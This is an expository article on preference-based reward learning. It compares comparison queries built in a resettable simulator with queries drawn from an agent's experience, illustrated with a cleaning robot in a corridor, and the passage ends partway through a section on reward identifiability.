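# Comparison queries for reward learning: building them in a resettable simulator or drawing them from the agent's experience

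## Comparison queries, resets and what each costs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, acts in an environment and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that follows each action, and a programmer normally writes the function that computes it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the function would have to work on a robot's raw sensor readings.

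In preference-based reward learning, a person watches two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. Each pair is a comparison query. Software fits a reward function to many such answers, and the agent then trains on the fitted function. People can answer these queries even when they could not demonstrate the task themselves, for instance when it involves steering a robot arm with many joints. The drawback is that each answer gives at most one bit of information, as Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) point out in *APReL*.

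Because each answer gives so little information, the choice of pair matters a good deal, and it depends on where the pair can come from. In a synthesized query, the learner generates both stretches of behaviour for the query, which requires a simulator that can start in any state. Without such a simulator, the learner has to use an experienced query, taking both stretches from behaviour the agent has already produced in its environment.

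### A robot in a corridor

A small cleaning robot works in a corridor of ten cells, numbered 0 to 9, with a charger in cell 0 and a rug covering cell 7. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the robot's cell and its remaining charge, out of 20 units. An action is what the robot does in one step (left, right or stay), and each action uses one unit of charge unless the robot is at the charger. The wheels sometimes slip, so "right" occasionally leaves the robot where it was. States, actions, the probabilities of each next state and a reward make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning.

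A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "go right until the charge falls to 10, then go back". Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. If the sensors capture only part of the state, as a camera does, the segment contains observations instead of states.

The reward function assigns a number to each state and action, and the reward of a segment, R, is the sum over its steps. The agent never sees these numbers. Suppose the owner cares only about whether the robot goes on the rug. Each step on it is worth +1 if the owner wants it vacuumed and −1 if the owner wants the robot to keep off, and the learner has to find out which. Robotics papers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features that a designer lists in advance, so learning the reward means learning the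 weights. In the corridor, the only feature is the number of steps on the rug, and its weight is unknown.

No set of comparisons can fully determine the reward. If every step in the corridor gave 5 more points, the total rewards of two segments of equal length would still differ by the same amount, and the owner would give the same answers. In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020) give this as one reason why standard algorithms, which need the actual reward values, do not transfer to learning from preferences.

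### The Bradley-Terry rule

People do not always pick the segment with the higher reward, least of all when the two are close. The Bradley-Terry rule, which dates from 1952, turns this into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in summed reward. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues fit their reward function with this rule, but they assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the right answer is. This correction lowers the 98% to about 93%.

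*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) uses a different answer model, in which the expert tends to favour the segment closer to what a target policy would have done from the same state. The model uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic one, and the learner recovers a policy rather than a reward function.

### Information gain

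Before it asks anything, the learner holds a probability distribution over candidate reward functions. The information gain of a query is the expected drop, in bits, in the uncertainty of that distribution after one answer. Uncertainty here means Shannon entropy (H), which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Entropy over reward functions is awkward to compute, since there may be infinitely many of them. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, avoid the difficulty by rearranging the same quantity into entropies of the answer, which has only two possible values:

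information gain = H(answer) − expected H(answer, once the reward is known)

The first term measures how badly the learner predicts the answer. The second term, which is subtracted, measures how unsure the person would be, averaged over the candidate rewards. A query is good when the candidate rewards predict different answers, each with high probability.

Suppose the learner in the corridor considers the two rug hypotheses equally likely. Segment A starts in cell 6 with 14 units of charge, moves right and then spends two steps on the rug. Segment B starts in the same state and stays in cell 6. A's summed reward minus B's is +2 under one hypothesis and −2 under the other. The learner has 1 bit of uncertainty about the owner's answer. Under either hypothesis, the owner would prefer the segment with the higher summed reward 88% of the time, so 0.53 bits of uncertainty would remain even if the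 learner knew the reward. The expected information gain about the reward is the difference, 0.47 bits. If A spends four steps on the rug instead of two, the gain rises to 0.87 bits.

Two segments that never leave cells 0 to 3 have zero reward under both hypotheses, so the answer is a coin toss even once the reward is known, and the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Without the subtraction, a learner would consider only its own uncertainty about the answer and rate this pair as highly as the rug pair. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives a household example in which a robot, trying to halve its uncertainty about the right speed, asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart.

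The learner should therefore ask about the rug. Whether it can depends on how it gets the robot there.

### Two papers and their assumptions about resets

Wilson and colleagues assume what they call a strong simulator, which takes a start state, a policy and a length, and returns a sampled trajectory of that length. This is a resettable simulator, meaning that a learner can put it in any state and run it forward. Both segments of each query begin in the same state, so these are common-start queries, like the rug pair above.

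The simulator approach also assumes that the learner has a start-state distribution, which is meant to yield states that are feasible and potentially relevant to the target policy. A designer can build domain knowledge into this distribution, for example by leaving out states in which a simulated bicycle has already crashed, or can just set bounds on each variable and sample uniformly between them.

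Christiano and colleagues describe their queries as very similar to those built in a resettable simulator, except that they do not assume they can reset the system to an arbitrary state. Their segments therefore generally begin in different states, which they say makes the answers harder to interpret. A footnote on start states adds that in their high-dimensional tasks "random states will not be reachable" and the intended policy occupies only a low-dimensional part of the state space.

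The footnote contains two objections, and the corridor example illustrates both. A state drawn at random might be "cell 9 with a full battery", which cannot occur because the only charger is nine cells away. Another draw might be "cell 9 with 1 unit left", which can occur, but no sensible policy would lead there, so a comparison from that state has little bearing on the behaviour the owner cares about. A designer can rule out such cases by hand when the state has two variables, but this is much harder when the state is a screen of pixels, because almost no random image is a frame of the game.

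Christiano and colleagues had environments they could reset, since they ran their experiments in a physics simulator and an Atari emulator. In *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*, Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) list both among the field's standard simulators and note that returning a simulator to a state it has already been in is typically easy. The obstacle named in the footnote is finding start states worth using. Leaving resets unused was also common practice. According to *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024), almost all research on algorithm design works only from whole trajectories, even though simulators are widely available.

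### Levels of access

Learners can have different degrees of access to an environment. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) ranks knowing the transition probabilities above sampling from any chosen state, and ranks both above sampling along a single forward path, because a learner with more access can always imitate one with less. It helps to distinguish six levels of access for comparison queries.

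At the top level, which the survey *AI Planning* (2024) calls analytic access, the learner has the equations of motion. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) describe a query at this level by one shared initial state, two sequences of actions and the actions of any other agents in the scene. A numerical optimizer can adjust all of these at once. This approach follows *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method for synthesizing queries that satisfy the system's dynamics. The learner can show any pair of trajectories that obeys the equations, including pairs that no policy it has trained would produce.

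With a resettable simulator, the learner can sample what happens next but cannot read the probabilities directly. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this kind of simulator, also called a generative model, as one that returns an independent sample of the next state for any state and action. The learner can request a comparison between runs of any two policies from any state it can specify, though chance decides how each run turns out. According to the textbook, this access separates learning from exploration, because the learner need not find a route to a state before studying it. However, specifying a state can be difficult in large problems because, as Yin and colleagues object, the agent may not know which states exist. For example, it may not know which positions and velocities of a robotic arm are physically valid.

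A partial reset avoids that problem by restarting only from states already visited or recorded, which are valid because they have occurred. In software, this can be as simple as saving a checkpoint. The learner can then show common-start queries with fresh continuations from any of these states, but if the corridor robot has never passed cell 3, the learner cannot start a segment beside the rug. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separately treats a related case, in which the learner can restart from a fixed, exploratory distribution of states. Wilson and colleagues' start-state distribution is similar.

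A learned dynamics model is fitted to recorded transitions to predict the next state, and is used in place of a simulator. It fits the ordering least well. The learner can start it in any state and show any pair, as with a full simulator, but the segments are predictions. A model fitted to cells 0 to 3 has no data on how the wheels behave on a rug, so the owner may be judging a segment that could not happen. Whether this is better than a partial reset depends on how wrong the model is in the states that matter.

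In the next setting, every episode begins from a fixed start. A person or mechanism returns the robot to its charger after each run, and it can't be reset to any other state. The learner can make experienced queries, which compare any two segments cut from past runs. Two opening segments always share a start state. Later segments can share one too, but arranging this takes more work. The method that Xu and colleagues propose for learning without a simulator steers the agent towards a chosen state and asks for a comparison once two runs have passed through it and continued differently.

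The lowest level is one unbroken run without resets. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that natural, open-world settings provide no reset mechanism. The learner can show any two segments from its single history, but they share a start state only if the robot has returned to that state on its own. Some methods train a second policy to bring it back. *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023) presents a system at this level that needs no manual resets and uses crowdsourced comparisons for guidance.

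### Why answers and steps have separate counts

A learner needs answers from people and trajectories from the environment. Xu and colleagues count the two separately because answers often cost more than exploration. Comparison complexity is the number of human answers a method needs to reach a given accuracy, and step complexity is the number of environment or simulator steps it needs. They consider a method accurate enough if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy whose expected reward is within a small amount ε of the best possible.

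The number of queries and the number of environment steps can differ widely. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues took 3 to 5 seconds to answer an average query. Teaching an agent to keep level with other cars in a driving game took about 1,300 queries and 4 million frames of play, or about 3,000 frames per answer. That ratio is well worth accepting in a simulator. On a physical robot, each step takes real time and wears out parts, so the burden of collecting steps relative to answering queries may be quite different.

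Computing time is a third drawback. Bıyık and Sadigh find that carefully synthesizing a query can take so long that the person has to wait, so they accept more queries to shorten the wait.

The effect of a missing reset depends on whether the agent can reach the informative states by itself. In the corridor, the shorter rug pair takes 6 steps in a resettable simulator, 3 for each segment. Without a reset, the robot must first travel six cells from the charger for each segment, so the same pair takes 18 steps if the wheels do not slip. The owner gives one answer either way, so only the number of steps increases. An untrained robot that moves at random will seldom get as far as cell 7 on one charge. It can keep asking anyway and use up answers on pairs that provide 0 bits, or it can wait and use up steps until a run happens to reach the rug.

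## Building queries with a simulator that can start anywhere

With a resettable simulator, the learner can place the cleaning robot in cell 6 and ask about the rug straight away. It builds each query in five steps:

1. Choose a start state. The learner draws one from the start-state distribution or, if it has the equations of motion, optimizes the start state along with everything else.
2. Generate two trajectories from that state. The learner can run two policies, try two random sequences of actions, or let a numerical optimizer pick the actions.
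3. Score the pair by estimating how much an answer would teach. Most pairs score badly, so the learner usually repeats the first three steps many times before it settles on one.
4. Show the pair to a person and ask which trajectory is better.
5. Update. The learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the person's answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

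In the corridor, the learner starts with 50% on each rug hypothesis and shows the pair from cell 6, in which one segment spends two steps on the rug and the other stays off it. Suppose the owner picks the rug segment. That answer had a probability of 88% if the owner wants the rug vacuumed and 12% if not, so these become the learner's new probabilities. The same answer to a repeat of the question would raise the 88% to 98%. But the repeat has an expected information gain of only 0.21 bits, compared with 0.47 for the first question, because the learner can already guess the answer. The learner therefore has to rescore its candidates after every answer.

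The second step can be done in many ways. Bıyık and colleagues generate 500,000 candidate queries from random actions and search that pool, but random actions seldom look like an attempt at anything. For a simulated moon lander, *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) instead drew ten reward functions at random, trained a policy on each and recorded 100 trajectories per policy. All 1,000 trajectories therefore come from policies trained to pursue some goal, even if it was not the user's.

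### Query by disagreement and expected belief change

Wilson and colleagues' learner is meant to recover a target policy, so it keeps a probability distribution over policies. It can't compute this distribution exactly, so it works with a sample of policies that fit the answers so far. Wilson and colleagues propose two rules for turning such samples into queries.

Query by disagreement is based on a method for training classifiers, in which the learner asks for a label only when two plausible classifiers disagree. Here, the learner draws a start state and two policies, simulates both policies from that state, and adds up the distances between their states and between their actions at each step. If the average total exceeds a threshold, the learner runs each policy once more and shows the person the two segments. Otherwise, it draws a new start state. If no state passes after a set number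 of tries, it uses the state and policies that disagreed most.

The threshold comes from the answer model and is about 1.64 at the noise level in the experiments. If one of the two policies were the expert's own and nothing in the system were random, the expert would pick that policy's segment at least 95% of the time for any pair above the threshold.

Suppose one policy drives the corridor robot rightward to the rug and stops there, while another leaves it where it is. Over three steps from cell 6, the disagreement is 4, because the two robots are one cell apart after each step, which adds 3, and their first actions differ by 1 if "right" counts as 1 and "stay" as 0. From cell 2, the disagreement is 9, because the first robot drives right at every step and keeps getting further from the second. Both pairs pass, and the second passes by more even though neither robot reaches the rug.

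The expert in this model favours the segment closer to the target policy, so they can answer a question about the pair from cell 2, because that policy either drives right from there or does not. An owner who cares only about reward would have to choose at random. Query by disagreement therefore suits a person who has a way of doing the task in mind, but it can waste questions on someone who judges only by results.

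Expected belief change is more selective. The learner first generates a set of candidate pairs, each from a random start state and two sampled policies. For each pair, it calculates how much its probabilities would change after each possible answer, then averages the two results, weighted by how likely each answer is. It measures the change by variational distance, the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all hypotheses. With the two rug hypotheses, the pair from cell 6 scores 0.76, because one probability rises by 0.38 and the other falls by 0.38. A pair that stays in cells 0 to 3 scores 0 because neither answer would change the probabilities.

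This look-ahead takes a lot of computation. Wilson and colleagues found that expected belief change took about ten times as long to compute as query by disagreement and performed slightly better in three of their four tasks.

### What the four benchmarks measured

In these experiments, a program simulated the expert. It compared each segment with a hand-designed, near-optimal policy and made random mistakes at the rate assumed in the answer model. Most segments lasted only about 10 steps, but those in the bicycle task lasted 300, which is still only a few seconds of riding. The experiments compared both selection rules with a random baseline, which drew start states from the same distribution but ran two policies drawn from the initial distribution, ignoring all answers so far.

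The gap was largest in Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley. The random baseline needed more than 500 queries to match what expected belief change achieved with 50. Choosing queries also helped a great deal in Cart-Pole, where a moving cart balances a pole. In both tasks, Wilson and colleagues found that the two segments in a random query were often hard to tell apart and that later random queries resembled earlier ones. They attribute this to plateaus, regions in which many different policy settings produce almost the same behaviour.

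The other two tasks showed only a slight benefit. In Acrobot, where a two-link robot swings itself into a handstand, the random baseline identified the target policy after 25 queries, so there was little left to improve. In the bicycle task, the start-state distribution already provided much of the possible benefit, for reasons discussed below.

Both the chosen queries and the random ones came from a simulator that could start anywhere, so the tenfold saving in Mountain Car measures the value of choosing well among synthesized queries. Measuring the value of the resets would have required another learner that applied the same selection rules to queries drawn from the agent's experience.

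### Letting an optimizer build the pair

Sadigh and colleagues assume more access than this, since their learner has the equations of motion. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, details the method for a car that shares the road with another car. The reward is a weighted sum of five features, which cover the road edges, the lane, speed, heading and closeness to the other car. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number never changes which trajectory is better, so the learner only considers weights inside a ball of radius 1. It initially treats every point in the ball as equally likely.

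Each query combines one scene (the start state and everything the other car does) with two action sequences for the user's car. The answer depends only on φ, the difference between the two trajectories' feature totals. If w is the list of weights, then w·φ is the difference in reward used in the Bradley-Terry rule.

Each φ defines a flat cut through the centre of the ball. Weights on one side favour trajectory A, and weights on the other favour trajectory B. If people never made mistakes, each answer would eliminate one side. Because they do, an answer only reduces the probability of the weights on that side, and reduces it most for those that contradict the answer most strongly.

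The learner picks the pair that removes the most volume. Volume here means the total probability left after the multiplication in step 5 but before the rescaling. Since the learner doesn't know which answer will come, it scores a pair by whichever answer removes less:

score = min( E[1 − P(A preferred, given w)], E[1 − P(B preferred, given w)] )

E stands for the average over the learner's current distribution of weights, and the learner estimates this average from random samples. The estimate changes smoothly with φ, and φ changes smoothly with the start state and the actions of both cars. An optimizer can therefore calculate how a small change in any of these would affect the score, adjust them all slightly to improve it, and repeat. A simulator that only returns sampled next states does not provide these rates of change directly, so the learner would normally search over candidate queries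 instead.

Sadigh tested the method on a simulated user with known weights, measuring how closely the learned weights pointed in the same direction as the true ones. One baseline drew a random scene and two plausible sets of weights, then showed the best trajectory for each set. The other used the volume score but searched only a fixed sample of queries. The full method learned significantly better weights than either. The test statistic was much larger against the first baseline (122) than against the second (35), which suggests that choosing queries by the volume score mattered more than synthesizing them.

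A further test supports this reading. When the learners could pick any feature difference without producing trajectories for it, choosing queries still helped, but synthesizing them no longer beat searching a fixed set. Sadigh attributes this to feature differences having few dimensions, so that a fixed set covers them well. Synthesis was useful when the learner had to find real trajectories in a space too large to sample densely. Here too, every learner could set up scenes freely, so we can learn little from the results about the value of resets.

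People who used the system preferred driving based on their learned weights to driving based on altered weights. However, most of them ended up with very similar weights after ten questions, which Sadigh attributes to the features and the simulator. A weighted sum can only express preferences about features that someone has listed. Less structured reward functions can avoid this limit, but Biyik, Huynh and colleagues say in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* that such functions need tremendous amounts of data in the related field of learning from demonstrations.

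### Why two identical trajectories get the top score

The volume score is flawed because it is highest whenever the learner's prediction is 50-50, whatever the reason for that prediction. If P(A) is the learner's overall predicted probability that the person will prefer A, then the answer "A" removes an expected volume of 1 − P(A), which equals P(B). The score is therefore the smaller of P(A) and P(B), which has a maximum of one half when the two are equal.

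Two identical trajectories meet this condition perfectly. Their difference in reward is 0 under every hypothesis, so every hypothesis gives each answer a probability of one half. Whichever answer the person gives, step 5 removes half the volume by halving the probability of every hypothesis. The rescaling then doubles every probability, so the learner gains no information from the query.

Four pairs from the corridor show how differently the scores behave, with both rug hypotheses equally likely at the start:

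| Pair | Chance that the owner picks the first segment (wants rug vacuumed / wants robot kept off) | Volume removed | Expected belief change | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical segments | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Two different segments in cells 0 to 3 | 50% / 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 bits |
| Two steps on the rug, or none | 88% / 12% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.47 bits |
| Four steps on the rug, or none | 98% / 2% | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.87 bits |

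Volume removal rates all four pairs the same, because it has no counterpart to the subtracted term in the information gain.

Bıyık and colleagues prove more generally that, for a query with K options, no set of trajectories can score more than 1 − 1/K, and that K copies of a single trajectory reach this maximum. Under information gain, the same query has the lowest possible score. Switching to information gain does not increase the computational complexity.

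Volume removal had nevertheless worked in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues suggest this is because the score has many local peaks, and the optimizer tends to stop at one of them before it finds the useless global maximum. A better optimizer could therefore have produced worse questions. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* points out that the problem also affects pairs that are merely similar, because the robot and the person are then both uncertain which is better.

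Bıyık and colleagues compared the two measures on 100 simulated users in each of four environments: an abstract linear system, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles. Information gain led to faster learning in all of them, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing tasks and 12 for a physical version of the robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks. In the driving and tossing tasks, they were also significantly more likely to say they could not distinguish the options when volume removal had chosen them, and they preferred the final behaviour learned with information gain.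 *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same ordering of the two methods, but it uses the same four environments and the same 15 questions per method, so it adds little independent support.

Another remedy is to let people answer "about equal". In their model, two identical trajectories then no longer get the top volume score, because the person will often choose that answer. The option reduced wrong answers under both measures and sped up learning, though volume removal still lagged behind information gain. Some of the improvement comes from the "about equal" answers themselves. When the researchers discarded them, learning slowed in three of the four environments and hardly changed in the linear system.

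### Choosing queries in batches

Optimizing each query separately can keep people waiting. Bıyık and Sadigh measured an average of 79 seconds per query for a driving task and 189 seconds for a simulated swimmer. Choosing ten queries at a time reduced the average to between 4 and 6 seconds per query in all five tasks they timed. They found that 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving. At these speeds, computing 70 driving queries would take about an hour and a half one at a time, and less than seven minutes in batches.

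Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favours the batch methods. Those methods searched pairs prepared in advance, while the one-at-a-time method optimized each pair from scratch. They argue that batches would still be faster without this advantage, because the one-at-a-time method also has to resample the weights after every answer.

A drawback of batches is that the learner has to pick the second question before it knows the answer to the first. The ten best pairs may all be versions of the same question. In the corridor, two near-copies of the rug pair seem to provide 0.95 bits together, but they would provide only 0.69. A good batch needs queries that are both informative and different from each other.

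Bıyık and Sadigh tried four ways of achieving this. All of them started from 500,000 sampled pairs and used their estimated scores:

- Greedy selection takes the ten highest-scoring pairs, even if they are nearly the same.
- Medoid selection takes the 200 highest-scoring pairs, groups them into ten clusters by their feature differences and picks the most central pair in each cluster.
- Boundary medoid selection does the same, but first discards pairs that do not lie on the outer boundary of the 200.
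- Successive elimination finds the two most similar pairs among the 200, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats this until ten remain.

Among the batch methods, greedy selection did worst on the linear system and successive elimination did best, though some of the differences were too small to be conclusive. Optimizing one query at a time needed the fewest answers on that system but performed poorly on the moon lander and the tossing robot, where Bıyık and Sadigh suspect the optimizer got stuck on poor solutions. Searching a large random pool avoids that problem, so a batch method can sometimes be better on both counts.

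Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, replace the volume score with information gain. They choose the batch with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours sets with dissimilar members. They adapt it to favour informative queries as well, and report that it performed better than their earlier methods. The batch contains common-start queries, but different pairs can start in different states. Several people can answer a batch at the same time if they want roughly the same thing.

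The learner learns the most from early answers, so Bıyık and Sadigh suggest starting with small batches and increasing the size later. Small batches would let the learner use the first few answers quickly, and larger ones would save computing time once each answer makes less difference.

### How synthesized queries go wrong

Wilson and colleagues' bicycle task shows why the choice of start states matters. The bicycle counts as fallen once it leans more than 12 degrees from vertical, and most combinations of lean, handlebar angle and turning speed lead to a fall that no rider could prevent. Two very different policies that start in such a state produce almost the same fall. Wilson and colleagues therefore drew start states only from positions close to balance. A poor rider soon wobbles from there and a good one does not, so the two are easy to compare.

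If a learner that uses query by disagreement keeps drawing new start states without finding a pair above the threshold, that is a clear sign of bad start states. The learning curve is harder to interpret. If most start states are hopeless, chosen queries may do no better than random ones, because neither kind can show a meaningful difference. But chosen queries also did no better than random ones in the bicycle task, after the designers had restricted the start states, because good policies were not rare and even random pairs usually separated them from bad ones.

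Restricting the start states too much can rule out useful queries. The bicycle designers lost little, since there was nothing useful to ask about a bicycle that was bound to fall. But if the designer in the corridor example allowed only cells 0 to 3 because the robot spends most of its time there, that would rule out every short query about the rug. The learner would compute a low information gain for every candidate query, and the designer couldn't tell from that number whether the reward was already known or the start states were too restricted.

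Optimizing the start state avoids the need for a hand-made distribution, but gives the learner more freedom to create strange scenes. Sadigh sees some of this freedom as an advantage, because the learner can ask about moral dilemmas that hardly ever occur in recorded driving. But the learner can also produce traffic that no driver will ever meet. In later experiments, Bıyık and Sadigh fixed the other agents' actions to get more realistic trajectories.

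A second kind of failure is a pair that people cannot rank. The two segments may look the same, as in the plateaus of Mountain Car, or look different but seem equally good or bad. In the tossing task, some of Bıyık and Sadigh's participants did not know how to compare throws that landed between the two baskets, and the weights learned from their answers remained much less certain. A designer can detect such pairs by offering an "about equal" answer or, without that option, by repeating a few queries later in the session and checking whether people contradict themselves.

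An inaccurate simulator causes a subtler problem, because a search for high-scoring queries tends to find ones that score well due to the simulator's errors. Suppose the corridor simulator leaves out the battery. The learner could then build a pair in which the robot vacuums the rug for 50 steps, which the real robot cannot do on 20 units of charge. Information gain would favour this pair over a realistic one, since a longer stay on the rug makes the owner's answer more predictable under each hypothesis.

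The owner's answer to such a query still shows whether the rug should be vacuumed, unless the error influences the choice. For example, if the owner likes the long clean only because it seems to use no charge, the learner would attribute that preference to the rug. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues synthesize behaviour with a learned model and let the designer trade realism against informativeness.

Errors can also be dangerous if a physical robot performs the trajectories. Bıyık and Sadigh warn that safety-critical systems need further research to ensure the optimizer never tries unsafe inputs.

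### Checks before asking

A designer can catch most of these problems without using up any human answers:

1. Score a pair of identical trajectories. Under information gain, the result should be zero. If the pair ties for first place, the score is measuring only the learner's uncertainty about the answer.
2. Run several very different policies from each proposed start state. If all the segments look alike, discard the state. It also helps to run the current policies from the ordinary start and see whether any of them gets close to the proposed one, though a rare but important state may fail this test.
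3. Score some random pairs from the same start-state distribution. If the chosen pairs score no higher, the extra computing is probably not worthwhile.
4. Replay both action sequences with slightly different simulator settings, such as more friction or more wheel slip. If the outcome changes completely, the person may be about to judge an accident of the simulation. A short replay on the real system is a better test where it is safe.
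5. Watch the pair in the form in which the person will see it, since a large difference in features may be invisible in a video. Bıyık and colleagues suggest a penalty that favours pairs in which one feature differs much more than the others, because people may find these easier to interpret.
6. Compare the queries within a batch and remove near-copies.
7. Subtract the cost of asking from the information gain. Bıyık and colleagues show that a learner using information gain should stop exactly when even the best available query is worth less than it costs. If an answer costs as much as 0.3 bits are worth, and the two-step rug pair is the only one available, the learner should ask about it once, for 0.47 bits, and not ask again for 0.21.

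## Measuring the information lost without resets

A learner without resets can score queries by the same rules as a learner with a simulator, but it has fewer pairs to choose from. A designer can estimate how much information it loses by comparing the score of the best pair in the agent's experience with that of the best pair a simulator could have produced.

### Why the best synthesized pair is at least as good

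Suppose a simulator reproduces the environment exactly, and the learner can choose the start state and actions of each segment. The simulator can then produce anything the agent has actually done. The experienced pairs are therefore a subset of the pairs the learner could synthesize, and the highest score in a subset cannot exceed the highest score in the full set:

best gain among experienced pairs ≤ best gain among synthesized pairs

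This holds only for the next question, and only if both sides use the same candidate rewards, probabilities and answer model. The two sides can also be equal. For example, a corridor robot that stays on the rug in some runs and off it in others may already have recorded a pair as good as any a simulator could add.

The learner must also be free to pair any two segments. Wilson and colleagues' learner builds only common-start queries, so it could never pair a segment that starts on the rug with one that starts at the charger. A query drawn from experience can, although the owner's answer might then partly reflect the different starting points. The argument likewise fails if the start-state distribution leaves out part of the corridor.

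Even when a better pair exists, the learner may not find it, because its optimizer can stop at a local peak. When Bıyık and colleagues repeated their comparison of information gain and volume removal using an optimizer that could choose any actions, they left out the robot arm because its large action space would have made the search impractical. A learner with a simulator can therefore end up with a worse pair than one already in the agent's records.

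### Limits of the argument

Learners usually ask many questions and choose each one greedily, for its immediate gain. Bıyık and colleagues explain that planning the best sequence of queries is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Having more pairs to choose from could make a greedy learner do worse, though it could never hurt a perfect planner, which could ignore the extra ones.

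*Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives an example that shows why. In terms of rewards, suppose there are 100 equally likely reward functions, and 99 of them call for the same policy. The learner can ask 100 questions, each of which tests without error whether a particular reward function is the true one. All the questions provide the same information about the reward, so a learner that greedily maximizes this information has no reason to start with the only question that affects the policy. If it happens to leave that question until last, it will ask about 50 questions on average, whereas a learner whose experience allowed only that question would finish after one.

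Golovin and colleagues show that the obvious remedy, measuring information about the policy instead of the reward, can also take far more queries than the best plan, because some queries reveal little alone but a lot together. For example, one weight alone gives no information about whether two weights have the same sign.

Greedy selection is safer when answers contain no errors and the goal is to identify the reward itself. With 100 equally likely rewards, the expected number of questions is then at most 5.6 times the minimum possible. For noisy answers, *Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) proves results that depend on a separability condition on the noise. If separability is too small, greedy selection can fail to pick informative questions.

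The argument also fails if the simulator is imperfect. The real robot might catch a wheel on the rug's fringe, which a simulator that doesn't model the fringe cannot show. If the owner cares mainly about the fringe, the most informative pair may exist only in the agent's experience.

Finally, losing information does not always reduce performance. Suppose the owner would rather the robot bumped into the left wall than the right one. A learner with a simulator could gain almost a full bit by asking about this, but no good policy bumps into either wall, so the answer would not change what the robot does. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that narrowing down which policies could be best takes fewer answers than learning as much as possible about the reward.

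### An example with two weights

Suppose the corridor also has a desk over cell 8, and the owner wants the robot either to clean there or to keep away. The reward now has a rug weight and a desk weight. Each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other, so the learner starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. A step with only half the robot on the rug counts as 0.5.

With a simulator, the learner can build the same two-step rug pair as before, which differs by 2 on the rug feature and not at all on the desk feature. Its information gain is still 0.473 bits.

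Without resets, suppose the robot has only brushed the edge of the rug, and the segments in its best pair differ by 0.5. The owner then picks the better segment only 62.2% of the time. That leaves 0.956 bits of uncertainty about the answer even when the reward is known, so the gain is about 0.044 bits, roughly 11 times less. For small differences, the gain grows with the square of the difference, which is why making the difference four times smaller loses much more than three quarters of the information.

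The same loss can be measured by the number of answers the learner needs. If the owner's mistakes are independent, a learner that repeats the same query until it is at least 95% sure of the rug weight needs an average of 2.5 answers with the synthesized pair and about 22 with the experienced pair.

If the robot has never gone past cell 7, its experienced pairs provide zero bits about the desk weight because none of them varies the desk feature. However many questions the learner asks, it will still have 1 of its original 2 bits of uncertainty unless the robot tries new behaviour.

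An assumption that links the weights could fill some of this gap. If the designer believed that the two weights had an 80% chance of sharing a sign, knowing the rug weight would provide 0.28 bits about the desk weight. But that information would come from the designer's belief, which the owner's answers could not correct.

A feature can also vary without being identifiable. If the robot always spends as many steps under the desk as on the rug, the answers depend only on the sum of the two weights. When one weight is +1 and the other is −1, they cancel, and the learner eventually works out that the signs differ but never which weight is positive. A synthesized pair can separate the two weights by starting in cell 6 and visiting only the rug.

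An agent that performs well can be a poor source of queries if its behaviour has too little variety. In a small test environment, Pace and colleagues varied the quality of the recorded behaviour their learners worked from. The learners generally needed fewer answers when that behaviour was closer to optimal, except when it was fully optimal and lacked the variety needed to learn the reward.

### What comparisons can identify at all

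Even unlimited answers would leave some uncertainty about the reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly how much in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They assign a reward to each transition, which is a state, an action and the next state. A transition is impossible if taking the action in the first state can never lead to the next state.

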